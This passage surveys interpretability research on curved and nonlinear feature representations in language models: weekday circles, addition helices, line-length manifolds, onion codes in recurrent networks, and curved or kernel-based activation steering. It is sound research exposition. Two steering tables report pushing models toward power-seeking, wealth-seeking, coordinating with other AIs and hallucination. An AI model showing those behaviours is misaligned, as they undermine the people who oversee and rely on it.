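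This result fits a continuous angle, but it also fits seven separate regions. Suppose the score of the answer that belongs to day k is

r·cos(θ − θₖ)

where r and θ are the distance and angle of the edited point and θₖ is the angle of day k. The highest score always goes to the day with the nearest angle, whatever the distance. A map of the winning answers then shows seven equal wedges. A network that stored seven reference directions and picked the closest would produce the same map, because the prompts allow only seven answers.

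Engels and colleagues also looked for intermediate values by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the unmodified day names. The early version of each day was shifted towards the previous day and the late version towards the next. They obtained similar results with "morning" and "evening".

So the model can place activations between the seven points in a sensible order. But a mixture of two neighbouring days would look much the same, because the midpoint of the straight line between Sunday and Monday is only 10% closer to the centre than the arc of the circle is. The test also involved no intervention, so it doesn't show that later computation uses the intermediate positions. Showing this would require a task whose answer depends on the time of day as well as the day.

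Whether the model uses a continuous angle or seven regions matters less for the linear representation hypothesis than the fact that the feature occupies a plane. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After a debate among researchers, Engels and colleagues added "One-Dimensionally" to the title and conceded in a footnote that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace of more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues still list the circles as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis.

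### A helix for addition

Numbers increase steadily, but their last digits repeat. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found both patterns in the activations of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The three models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99.

In GPT-J, the first principal component of the activations rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into repeating waves, found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

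a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring. They call a line combined with four circles a generalised helix. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only along the line and on the circle with period 100. Choosing the periods took some judgement. The period of 2 was missing when the analysis covered 361 numbers instead of 360, and they chose 100 partly because people count in tens.

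To test the model of the activations, they ran a problem such as a′ + b, replaced the activation of a′ with the fitted value for a, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. The table covers addition and five other tasks in GPT-J. It gives the average rise at each fit's best layer, as a percentage of the rise from patching in the whole activation. The helix, principal-component and polynomial fits each have nine terms.

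| Task | Helix | Circles without the line | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The percentages above 100 come from small rises in the score. On *a* modulo 2, the whole activation raised the score by only 0.98, compared with 8.34 for addition. For addition, the helix comes closest to the whole activation, and the circles account for most of the helix's effect, since leaving out the line reduces it only slightly. On division, multiplication and the equation, the principal components raise the score more than the helix does, so the activations must contain further structure that these tasks use.

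Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked whether the helix was flexible enough to fit anything. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the patches stopped working. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, the patches still worked. In a related test, they fitted a circle with period 100 and a line to all numbers except those ending in 3. The missing numbers landed about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Leaving some items out would be a much weaker test with only seven days than with a hundred numbers. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation harmed addition about as much as removing the entire activation, which suggests that addition depends on them.

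### How the model might add on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had found in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. It adds two numbers on a circle by adding their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

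The evidence for this sequence is uneven. At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine terms described the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did, when judged by patching. But the central step is missing. Adding angles requires an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b)

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes these products. Another known algorithm, "Pizza", also adds numbers on circles but combines them differently. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. They suspect that it uses additional methods.

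Other researchers have argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each implemented by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm. The patching results don't exclude this, because many heuristics could use the same helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" gives evidence against the idea that GPT-J adds numbers by adding their positions along a line. A line fitted to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997, but adding positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 29·√0.003, or about 1.6. The error must be below 0.5 to round to the correct sum. A probe can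 therefore have a very high R² and still be too imprecise to explain the computation.

GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it represents numbers with repeating patterns. Its wrong answers were 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. An error of 10 does not change a number's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Failing to carry the one could also produce answers that are 10 too low, but these were not significantly more common on problems that required carrying. The errors do not show whether GPT-J uses the helix or a code based on decimal digits, since a circle with period 10 is a code for the last digit.

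### A curve that tracks line length

A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to predict when a new line starts. Its input tokens aren't labelled with their lengths, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model predicted line breaks well by the third line of ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

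Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and needed six principal components to capture 95% of the variation in the averages, which form a curve that twists through six dimensions. The curve also advances fairly steadily along one direction, which is why a linear probe after layer 1 could predict the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985. The probe's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the model represents the count as a single direction.

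They tested the six-dimensional subspace in two ways. Setting it to zero at one early layer made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the second test, they used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters so far, where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. They edited the activation h to

h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. They made the change at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens. By varying c, they could change whether the model broke the line, even when they kept only the part of the edit inside the six dimensions. The formula resembles steering, but the added vector depends on the starting count, so the edit moves the activation from one point on the curve to another.

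Zeroing a subspace can remove other features that share it, and Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a subspace contains only one feature. They consider the experiment more justified here because the count is present at almost every token, which makes other features less likely to share the subspace.

The curvature helps the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head decides where to attend by multiplying two vectors. If the count i and the width k were positions on a straight line, the product i·k would keep growing with i instead of peaking when i reaches k. On a circle, the product is proportional to cos(θᵢ − θₖ), which is largest when the two angles match. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve against the other so that the product peaks slightly before the line of text is full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from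 17, but several heads with different offsets can together.

The geometry is simpler near the end of the network, where the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in subspaces almost at right angles, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary in three dimensions separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't, with a score of 0.91 on real text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So whether the model encodes length "linearly" depends on the layer and on which length is being considered.

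Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the prompt. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. Because the test did not edit the activations, the result cannot come from an off-distribution activation that the researchers wrote in.

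### One curve or ten separate features

The same data can also be described with ten features instead of a curve. A tool similar to a sparse autoencoder found these features, each of which responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. Adding up the ten features' directions, weighted by how active each feature is, reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks.

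Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent, apart from the reconstruction error, and prefer the curve where it makes the computation simpler to describe. Their interventions cannot distinguish between the two, because moving along the curve also changes the ten features. The separate features were still essential to the discovery. The team had begun with one-dimensional probes and patching and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly.

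T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open-weight models. Linear probes reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2, which was also poor at predicting line breaks. In every model tested except GPT-2, three principal components held 94% to 98% of the variation in the averages, so these curves take up fewer dimensions than Claude's. The study included no interventions. Because it wrapped all its text at 150 characters, the count so far and the number of characters remaining were nearly interchangeable, and the probes may have read either one.

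### Why networks might bend a feature

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a reason why a network might represent a one-dimensional quantity, such as a number or a date, in several dimensions. The extra dimensions let the next layer compute more functions of the quantity with linear readouts. If a network stores a quantity z along a line, every linear readout rises or falls steadily with z, so none can respond most strongly to values near 40. If the network stores both z and z², the activations lie on a curve in a plane, and the linear readout 80z − z² peaks at 40. Each further power of z that the network stores requires another dimension and increases the range of functions that linear readouts can compute.

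Gurnee and colleagues also argue that storing 150 counts along one direction would require either a very large range or very small gaps, while giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones distinct. Because of this compromise, the similarity between two counts' activations falls below zero and then becomes positive again as the counts move further apart. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its nearest neighbours and repels the rest.

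Modell and colleagues also ask what shape the curve should have. They describe a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, and assume that each value corresponds to one direction of the activation and that the correspondence is continuous. A range of values therefore gives a curve, a cycle gives a loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points, so the theory does not determine whether the days of the week are a continuous variable.

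They obtain a stronger result by also assuming that, for values close together, the cosine similarity of their activations is a smoothly decreasing function of the squared distance between the values. Then the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the feature's values. One can test this by comparing distances along the curve with distances between the feature's values.

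GPT-2's representations of twentieth-century years failed the test at first. They were in almost perfect order, but later years were further apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues then tried a scale based on log(2019 − year), because GPT-2 was released in 2019, and the correlation with distances along the curve rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The fit is impressive, but they chose the scale after the first one had failed.

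They also replotted the circles of days and months that Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral. In three dimensions, the points rise and fall along the third principal component, which the original two-dimensional plots did not show. The circle is therefore a flat projection of a more complicated loop. An edit that writes a day into the plane and replaces everything else with its average discards this third dimension, but Mistral's answers still change as intended.

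Before Modell and colleagues can test a feature, they need a plausible guess about the distances between its values, which would be hard to make for something like emotion. Their evidence is also observational. They suggest learning the map from a feature's values to its curve and using that map for steering, which a later section examines.

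## A recurrent network that stores sequences by magnitude

The circles, helices and curves in the previous section all lie in flat subspaces, which researchers can patch as a whole. A small recurrent network is a clearer counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. It stores several tokens along the same directions at different magnitudes, so no subspace holds just one of them.

### The repeat task

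A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single activation, which has to carry everything the network will need later. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat random sequences of one to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. After a special token marks the end of the input, the network has to output the whole sequence from the beginning, receiving each token it outputs as its next input.

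They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the activation h at each step by

h_t = (1 − z_t)·h_{t−1} + z_t·u_t

Here u_t is new content computed from the current token and the previous activation, and z_t is a gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The gate sets how much of the neuron's previous value is replaced by the new content, from none at 0 to all at 1. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six widths, from 48 to 1,024 neurons. The networks with 48 and 64 neurons repeated 95% and 97% of test sequences without a mistake, and the wider ones repeated nearly all of them.

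### Two tokens at two scales

Suppose a network has two neurons and two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). It stores a sequence as the first token plus 0.1 times the second.

| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| A A | (1.1, 0) |
| A B | (1, 0.1) |
| B A | (0.1, 1) |
| B B | (0, 1.1) |

To read (1, 0.1), the network outputs the token with the larger coordinate, A, and subtracts A at scale 1. That leaves (0, 0.1), where B has the larger coordinate, so the network outputs B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each token to reach the next.

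Suppose we want to replace only the first token of "A B" with the first token of "B A". The result should be "B B", or (0, 1.1). Patching the first coordinate gives (0.1, 0.1), where neither token is larger. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, −1) gives (0.1, 1), which is "B A", so the second token has changed too. No other direction works. The edit requires a change of (−1, 1), but the source and base differ by only (−0.9, 0.9), because the difference between their second tokens partly cancels the difference between their first. A subspace patch can copy at most the whole of that difference, so it can't make the edit.

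Reading the second token also fails. All four activations lie on one line in the order "A A", "A B", "B A", "B B", so the second token alternates between A and B, and no single cut-off separates the two.

An edit that uses the scales avoids this problem. Adding B − A at scale 1 to "A B" gives (0, 1.1), which encodes "B B". Adding A − B at scale 0.1 to "A B" gives (1.1, 0), which encodes "A A".

With more tokens, each scale has to be larger than all the later ones combined. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model in which each scale is 0.4 times the one before, so the later scales add up to at most two-thirds of it. The model solved the task perfectly in all five training runs. By the ninth token, the scale has shrunk to about 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how long a sequence can be.

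### Where linear patches failed

Before arriving at the onion hypothesis, Csordás and colleagues expected each position to have its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of DAS that learned both a rotation and which rotated coordinates belonged to each position. They then tested whether the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. Such a network can find the next token by looking up the pair that begins with the token it has just output, although repeated tokens would make this ambiguous.

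The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence.

| Edit | 48 neurons | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, one subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The test in the first row was harder than the others because it replaced about half the positions at once, while the others changed one token at a time. Comparing pairs with onions is fairer. In the two smallest networks, pairs scored 1% in both, and onions scored 83% and 87%.

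DAS might have failed to find subspaces in such small networks. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. Without that feedback, a network cannot easily identify which token to remove next. At a width of 64, the pair edit succeeded 95% of the time in these networks and the onion edit only 41%. So DAS can find linear codes at this width, and the onion edit does not work on every network that solves the task.

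The contrast also suggests that feedback matters at least as much as width. The 64-neuron networks without feedback solved the task too, and they used a largely linear code. This complicates the explanation that small networks use an onion code because they have too few neurons for a linear one. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 neurons could represent with orthogonal directions, whereas an onion code needs only 30 directions.

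### Editing a token at its own scale

The onion hypothesis came from how the gates behaved. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so each new token entered at a smaller scale. The gates in a 1,024-neuron network closed sharply and at different positions, which kept different tokens in different neurons.

Csordás and colleagues turned this observation into a formula. To replace the token a at position j with the token b, they changed the activation h to

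h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E_b − E_a), with s_j = g·γ^j + β·j + c

E_a and E_b are learned vectors for the two tokens, and ⊙ multiplies them by the scale s_j, neuron by neuron. The parameters g, γ, β and c each have one value per neuron. All of these were trained while the GRU's own weights stayed fixed. Fixing γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, reduced accuracy to 21%.

For a 64-neuron network, the formula has 2,176 learned numbers, 1,920 for the token vectors and 256 for the scales. A rotation in 64 dimensions alone has 2,016 free parameters, so the onion edit did not succeed by being much more flexible than the linear one. The same vectors and one rule for the scales also have to cover 7,830 combinations of position, old token and new token. A flexible learned map could fit many different codes, as a later section explains, so its success would be weaker evidence of which one the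 network uses. Here Csordás and colleagues specified the form of the code before fitting it, and a different form could easily have failed.

A successful edit with the formula is not enough to identify an onion, because the edit also worked 94% of the time in the 1,024-neuron networks, where each position has its own linear subspace. Every neuron has its own decay rate, so the formula can approximate a code in which different neurons store different positions. The evidence for onions in the smallest networks is the combination of the edit's success, the failure of the linear patches, and the gradual closing of the gates.

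Probe results from the 64-neuron networks support the same conclusion. A linear probe recovered the sequence with 1% accuracy and a general nonlinear probe with 4%, but a probe that removed one token at a time at the learned scales reached 97%. Someone who had tried only the first two might have concluded that the activation did not contain the sequence.

Garg and colleagues distinguish between storing features linearly and reading them linearly. The GRU stores a sequence linearly, in that the activation is roughly a sum of one vector for each token, but linear reading fails, as does linear patching of one position. The onion code therefore contradicts the claim that every feature has its own direction or flat subspace, but not the claim that networks store features by adding vectors.

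The code is also rather specialised, since it suits a network that recalls tokens in order or in reverse, but not one that has to recall the fifth token without the first four. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in large language models, which fit many features into comparatively small activations, but they tested only GRUs.

### Candidates in pretrained language models

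In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard cited the onion code as plainly nonlinear, but they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Researchers have since reported several candidates, though the evidence for them is weaker than for the GRU. Most of the language model counterexamples in the 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues are circles and spirals, which fit inside flat subspaces.

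*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) makes the most direct claim. It reports that a learned nonlinear map could control refusal in two models, while a linear map trained in the same way could not. However, the nonlinear map is flexible enough that it may succeed without matching a feature the model uses.

A competition to locate variables in language models produced another candidate for a nonlinearly encoded feature. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, scored the entries by interchange-intervention accuracy. One task was to change the country that Llama 3.1 8B associates with a city without changing the city's other attributes. DAS reached 64% at its best layer, and a version with an added nonlinear network reached 78%. A much simpler version that only passed the features through a tanh function, which maps values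 to between −1 and 1, reached 79%. On another task, finding the variable for carrying the one in addition, the tanh version and DAS both reached 65%.

The competition's nonlinear network was active only during training, so its better score might come from easier training rather than from a nonlinear feature. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls to rule out that the added components learn the variable themselves.

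*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation, failed to decode the relevant information in 11 of 72 combinations of model and task. Rescaling and shifting the activation first made decoding work in one of these cases, and a nonlinear probe succeeded in five of the other ten. But the logit lens can only read along the directions that the output layer uses, and a linear probe trained for the task might have found the information along other directions.

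The line-length representation from the previous section may contain another nonlinear feature. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the nearest point on the curve gives Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate of the character count, while the length of the activation's projection onto the six-dimensional subspace gives its confidence. If so, confidence is strictly nonlinear, like the word position encoded as a length in the first section's example. The edits that moved the activation from one count to another did not test whether this length encodes confidence.

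Other researchers have tested whether the length of the whole activation matters. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing only this length had almost no effect on a task about months, while changing only the direction affected the answers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that both matter in the Pythia models, where disturbing the direction and disturbing the length by the same distance impaired different abilities. We can learn little about onions from either result, because changing the length of the whole activation leaves the relative sizes of the tokens unchanged. For example, doubling (1, 0.1) gives (2, 0.2), in which the first token is still ten times as large as the second.

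Researchers have also found linear codes where one might expect nonlinear ones. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences generated by a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer would track the probability of each state, which depends on the earlier symbols in a complicated way. A linear probe read these probabilities almost perfectly from the first layer onward, and patching the probed subspace changed the models' predictions. However, a description based on short runs of recent symbols had a stronger causal effect, so the models may not rely mainly on the probabilities.

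Comparing numbers is a clearer case, because the activations for the numbers do form a curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. Patching along a single direction at layer 13 was still enough to change the model's answer. An attention head then copies the first number to the position of the second, along a direction nearly at right angles to the one that carries the second number. The two directions span a plane in a 3,584-dimensional space. Patching them separately worked about as well as patching the plane, which suggests that the model simply adds the two codes.

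The nonlinear step comes afterwards, when some neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges and later neurons combine the results. Patching changed which position the model took its answer from. When Hindupur and colleagues patched activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, the first number, rather than 60. They limit their conclusion to comparison because the same model may use the curve for other tasks, such as addition.

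## Steering along a straight line or along a curve

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, so raising the steering strength moves an activation along a straight line. If the values of a feature lie on a circle or some other curve, that line leaves the curve. Several groups have therefore tried steering along the curve, which often works better. It is harder to tell whether this means the model computes with the curve.

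### Halfway across a circle

Suppose again that a layer has two neurons and that its activations lie on a circle of radius 5. The vector from (3, 4) to the opposite point, (−3, −4), is (−6, −8). Adding half of this vector to (3, 4) gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle. No ordinary input produces this activation, because ordinary activations all have length 5. The centre also has no angle, so a later layer that uses the angle to determine the day cannot do so there.

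The problem remains with seven days on a circle, even though no two are exactly opposite. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is 22% of the radius from the circle's center. If the score of day k is r·cos(θ − θₖ), as in the earlier example, Tuesday and Wednesday have the highest scores there, but each has only a fifth of the score it gets at its own place on the circle.

Steering along the curve avoids the interior. Let γ(z) be the point on the curve at position z. To move an activation from z to z + α, we add

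γ(z + α) − γ(z)

This vector depends on the starting position. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which applies the formula to text-to-image models, points out that ordinary steering is the special case where the curve is a straight line. With γ(z) = c + z·w, the formula gives α·w for every input. The two methods should differ little on a gently bent curve, and *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that straight and curved paths between some pairs of personas nearly coincide.

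### Changing a model's estimate of a mean

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of path on a quantity that varies continuously. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, lists of whole numbers such as "533,460,689", drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so one can read the mean and spread of its prediction directly from the output.

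They collected activations for nine means from 300 to 700, keeping σ at 100, and found that the activations formed a smooth curve. They then tried to turn a prediction with a mean of 300 into one with a mean of 500 and the same spread, by editing the last layer in two ways:

- **Straight path:** add half the vector from the average activation for 300 to the average activation for 700.
- **Curved path:** fit a spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) through the averages for the different means, and move along it.

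Both edits could bring the mean to 500, but the straight path made the standard deviation much larger than 100, while the spline kept it close to 100. Sarfati and colleagues show this difference in plots but do not quantify it. For comparison, an equal mixture of the two end distributions would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224.

The straight path did not have to fail. Under a normal distribution, the log-probability of a number n is

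μ·n/σ² − n²/(2σ²) + a constant

where the constant is the same for every n. For a fixed σ, this expression changes linearly with μ. Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 therefore gives exactly those for a mean of 500, with the spread unchanged. A model whose last layer produced exact normal distributions could have placed the means on a straight line. Llama's predictions are only approximately normal, and the model rescales its final activation before computing the output. Either of these could account for the curve.

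Linear probes could read the mean from the activations with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, but steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 300 and 700 also distorted the spread. When Sarfati and colleagues instead steered smoothly through the probe vectors for the values in between, the spread stayed near 100, at least for means from 300 to 500. Reading the mean linearly was therefore much easier than changing it linearly without distorting the spread.

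### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. At layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a spline through the average activation for each answer. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions.

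For each pair of answers, they edited the activation at 50 points along each path. At each point, they measured the distance between the resulting output distribution p and the nearest distribution q on the curve of ordinary outputs:

−log Σ √(pᵢ·qᵢ)

The distance is zero when p and q are identical. The table gives the sum over the 50 points. The last two columns show how well distances along the curve of outputs correlate with distances between activations, measured either in a straight line or along the curve.

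| Task | Sum, straight path | Sum, curved path | Correlation, straight | Correlation, along curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, the curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to ordinary outputs. The straight paths for weekdays were still fairly close, with a summed distance of 0.93, or an average of only 0.019 per point. But on straight paths, the probability often jumped from one day to another without passing through the days between them. These jumps add little to the sum because the outputs just before and after a jump can both be ordinary.

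The comparison also favours the curve in two ways. First, the straight edit replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, erasing everything else the activation held about the prompt, while the curved edit replaced only the top 64 principal components. Second, the spline passes through the average for every answer, so a path from Monday to Thursday includes the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight path uses only its two endpoints. Joining the same averages with straight segments, within the same 64 dimensions, would show how much the curvature contributes.

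Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backward from outputs to activations. They chose a sequence of ordinary outputs, such as those leading from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce them. The search began on a straight line and ended closer to the activation curve. The R² between the paths it found and the curved path ranged from 0.47 for ages to 0.78 for letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is better evidence for the curve, because the search did not use the spline. However, the search covered only the top 32 principal components of ordinary activations. For every task except weekdays, a penalty also kept activations close to their normal length, to stop the search from taking a shortcut through very long ones. Other activations may therefore produce the same outputs.

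Curved paths also worked on a two-dimensional feature. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model random walks on a 5-by-5 grid of unrelated words, and the model learned from them which words were neighbours. Steering along one coordinate of a fitted surface changed the predicted row or column and left the other almost unchanged, while straight paths again produced jumps.

Their last test used a network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the output was a distribution over the car's positions that they calculated from the distances between the activation and the average activation for each position. The predicted images are more independent evidence. Halfway along a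 straight path, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, while along the curve it moved smoothly up the hill.

### Steering with kernels

To fit these splines, researchers must know a feature's values and usually their order, and must decide in advance whether the curve is open or closed. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) criticises this last requirement and proposes learning the shape without labels. Kernel methods need only two sets of examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, so researchers can apply them to behaviours with no obvious scale.

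Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, compare activations x and y using the polynomial kernel (x·y + γ)ᵖ, where γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. With two neurons and p = 2, this is equivalent to expanding each activation (h₁, h₂) into a longer list that contains h₁², h₂², h₁h₂, h₁ and h₂, suitably scaled, and taking the dot product of two such lists. The squared length h₁² + h₂² is linear in this list but not in the original activation. A straight step in the expanded space usually corresponds to a curved one in activation space.

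The method has four steps:

1. Find the principal components of the longer lists, which the kernel makes possible without writing the lists out.
2. Project the current activation onto these components and move it along the vector between the averages of the two sets.
3. Estimate which activation corresponds to the new point.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the projection lost.

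Raval and colleagues tested it on two small models. The first four rows of the table show the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. The other four show the rise in a score out of 100 that a language model gave free text for the trait. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
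|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigible | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humorous | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rude | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excited | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sad | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions, but in only three of the eight on free text. Raval and colleagues attribute its advantage to curvature. In a simulation with activations on patches of a sphere, the two methods performed about equally when the curvature was slight, and linear steering fell behind as it increased. The simulation shows that curvature can produce such an advantage, but it doesn't establish that curvature did so in the language models.

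*Kernelized Activation Steering*, published in October 2026, uses a kernel in a different way. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) give each activation x a score, which is its average similarity k(x, b) to the examples b that show the behaviour minus its average similarity k(x, a) to the examples a that do not. They then move x in the direction that raises the score fastest. If k(x, y) is the ordinary product x·y, this direction is the difference between the two averages, and the method reduces to linear steering. They instead used

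k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / (2σ²))

where σ now sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Each activation then moves towards nearby examples of the behaviour and away from nearby examples without it. Suppose the examples of the behaviour form two clusters, one on each side of the other examples. The two averages may coincide, which leaves linear steering with no direction at all, while the kernel method can still send each activation to the nearer cluster.

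They tested Gemma-2-9B-it with an instruction that discouraged each behaviour. The table gives the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

| Behaviour | No steering | Linear | Curveball | Kernelised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 27.5% | 40.2% |
| Corrigibility | 0.1% | 33.8% | 35.1% | 43.5% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% | 58.5% |

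Kernelised steering beat linear steering by 9 to 11 points on three of four behaviours and by less than one point on the fourth. Curveball did worse than linear steering on two of the four. No method had much effect on two further behaviours, survival instinct and sycophancy.

These gains are weak evidence for curves. Kernelised steering usually takes a single step, so each activation still moves in a straight line, but the direction differs between activations. A coarser version of the kernel, built from only 64 examples, raised corrigibility further, to 51.8%, so a more exact description of where the examples lie does not always steer better.

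Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, more directly compare one step with several. They trained a network to compute the steering step from the current activation and a written description of the concept, and applied it repeatedly so that the path could bend. They scored the results on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. On Gemma-2-2B-it, a single activation-dependent step scored 0.84, already better than prompting the model, which scored 0.76. Letting the path bend over three steps raised the score to 1.02.

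### Does the model compute with the curve?

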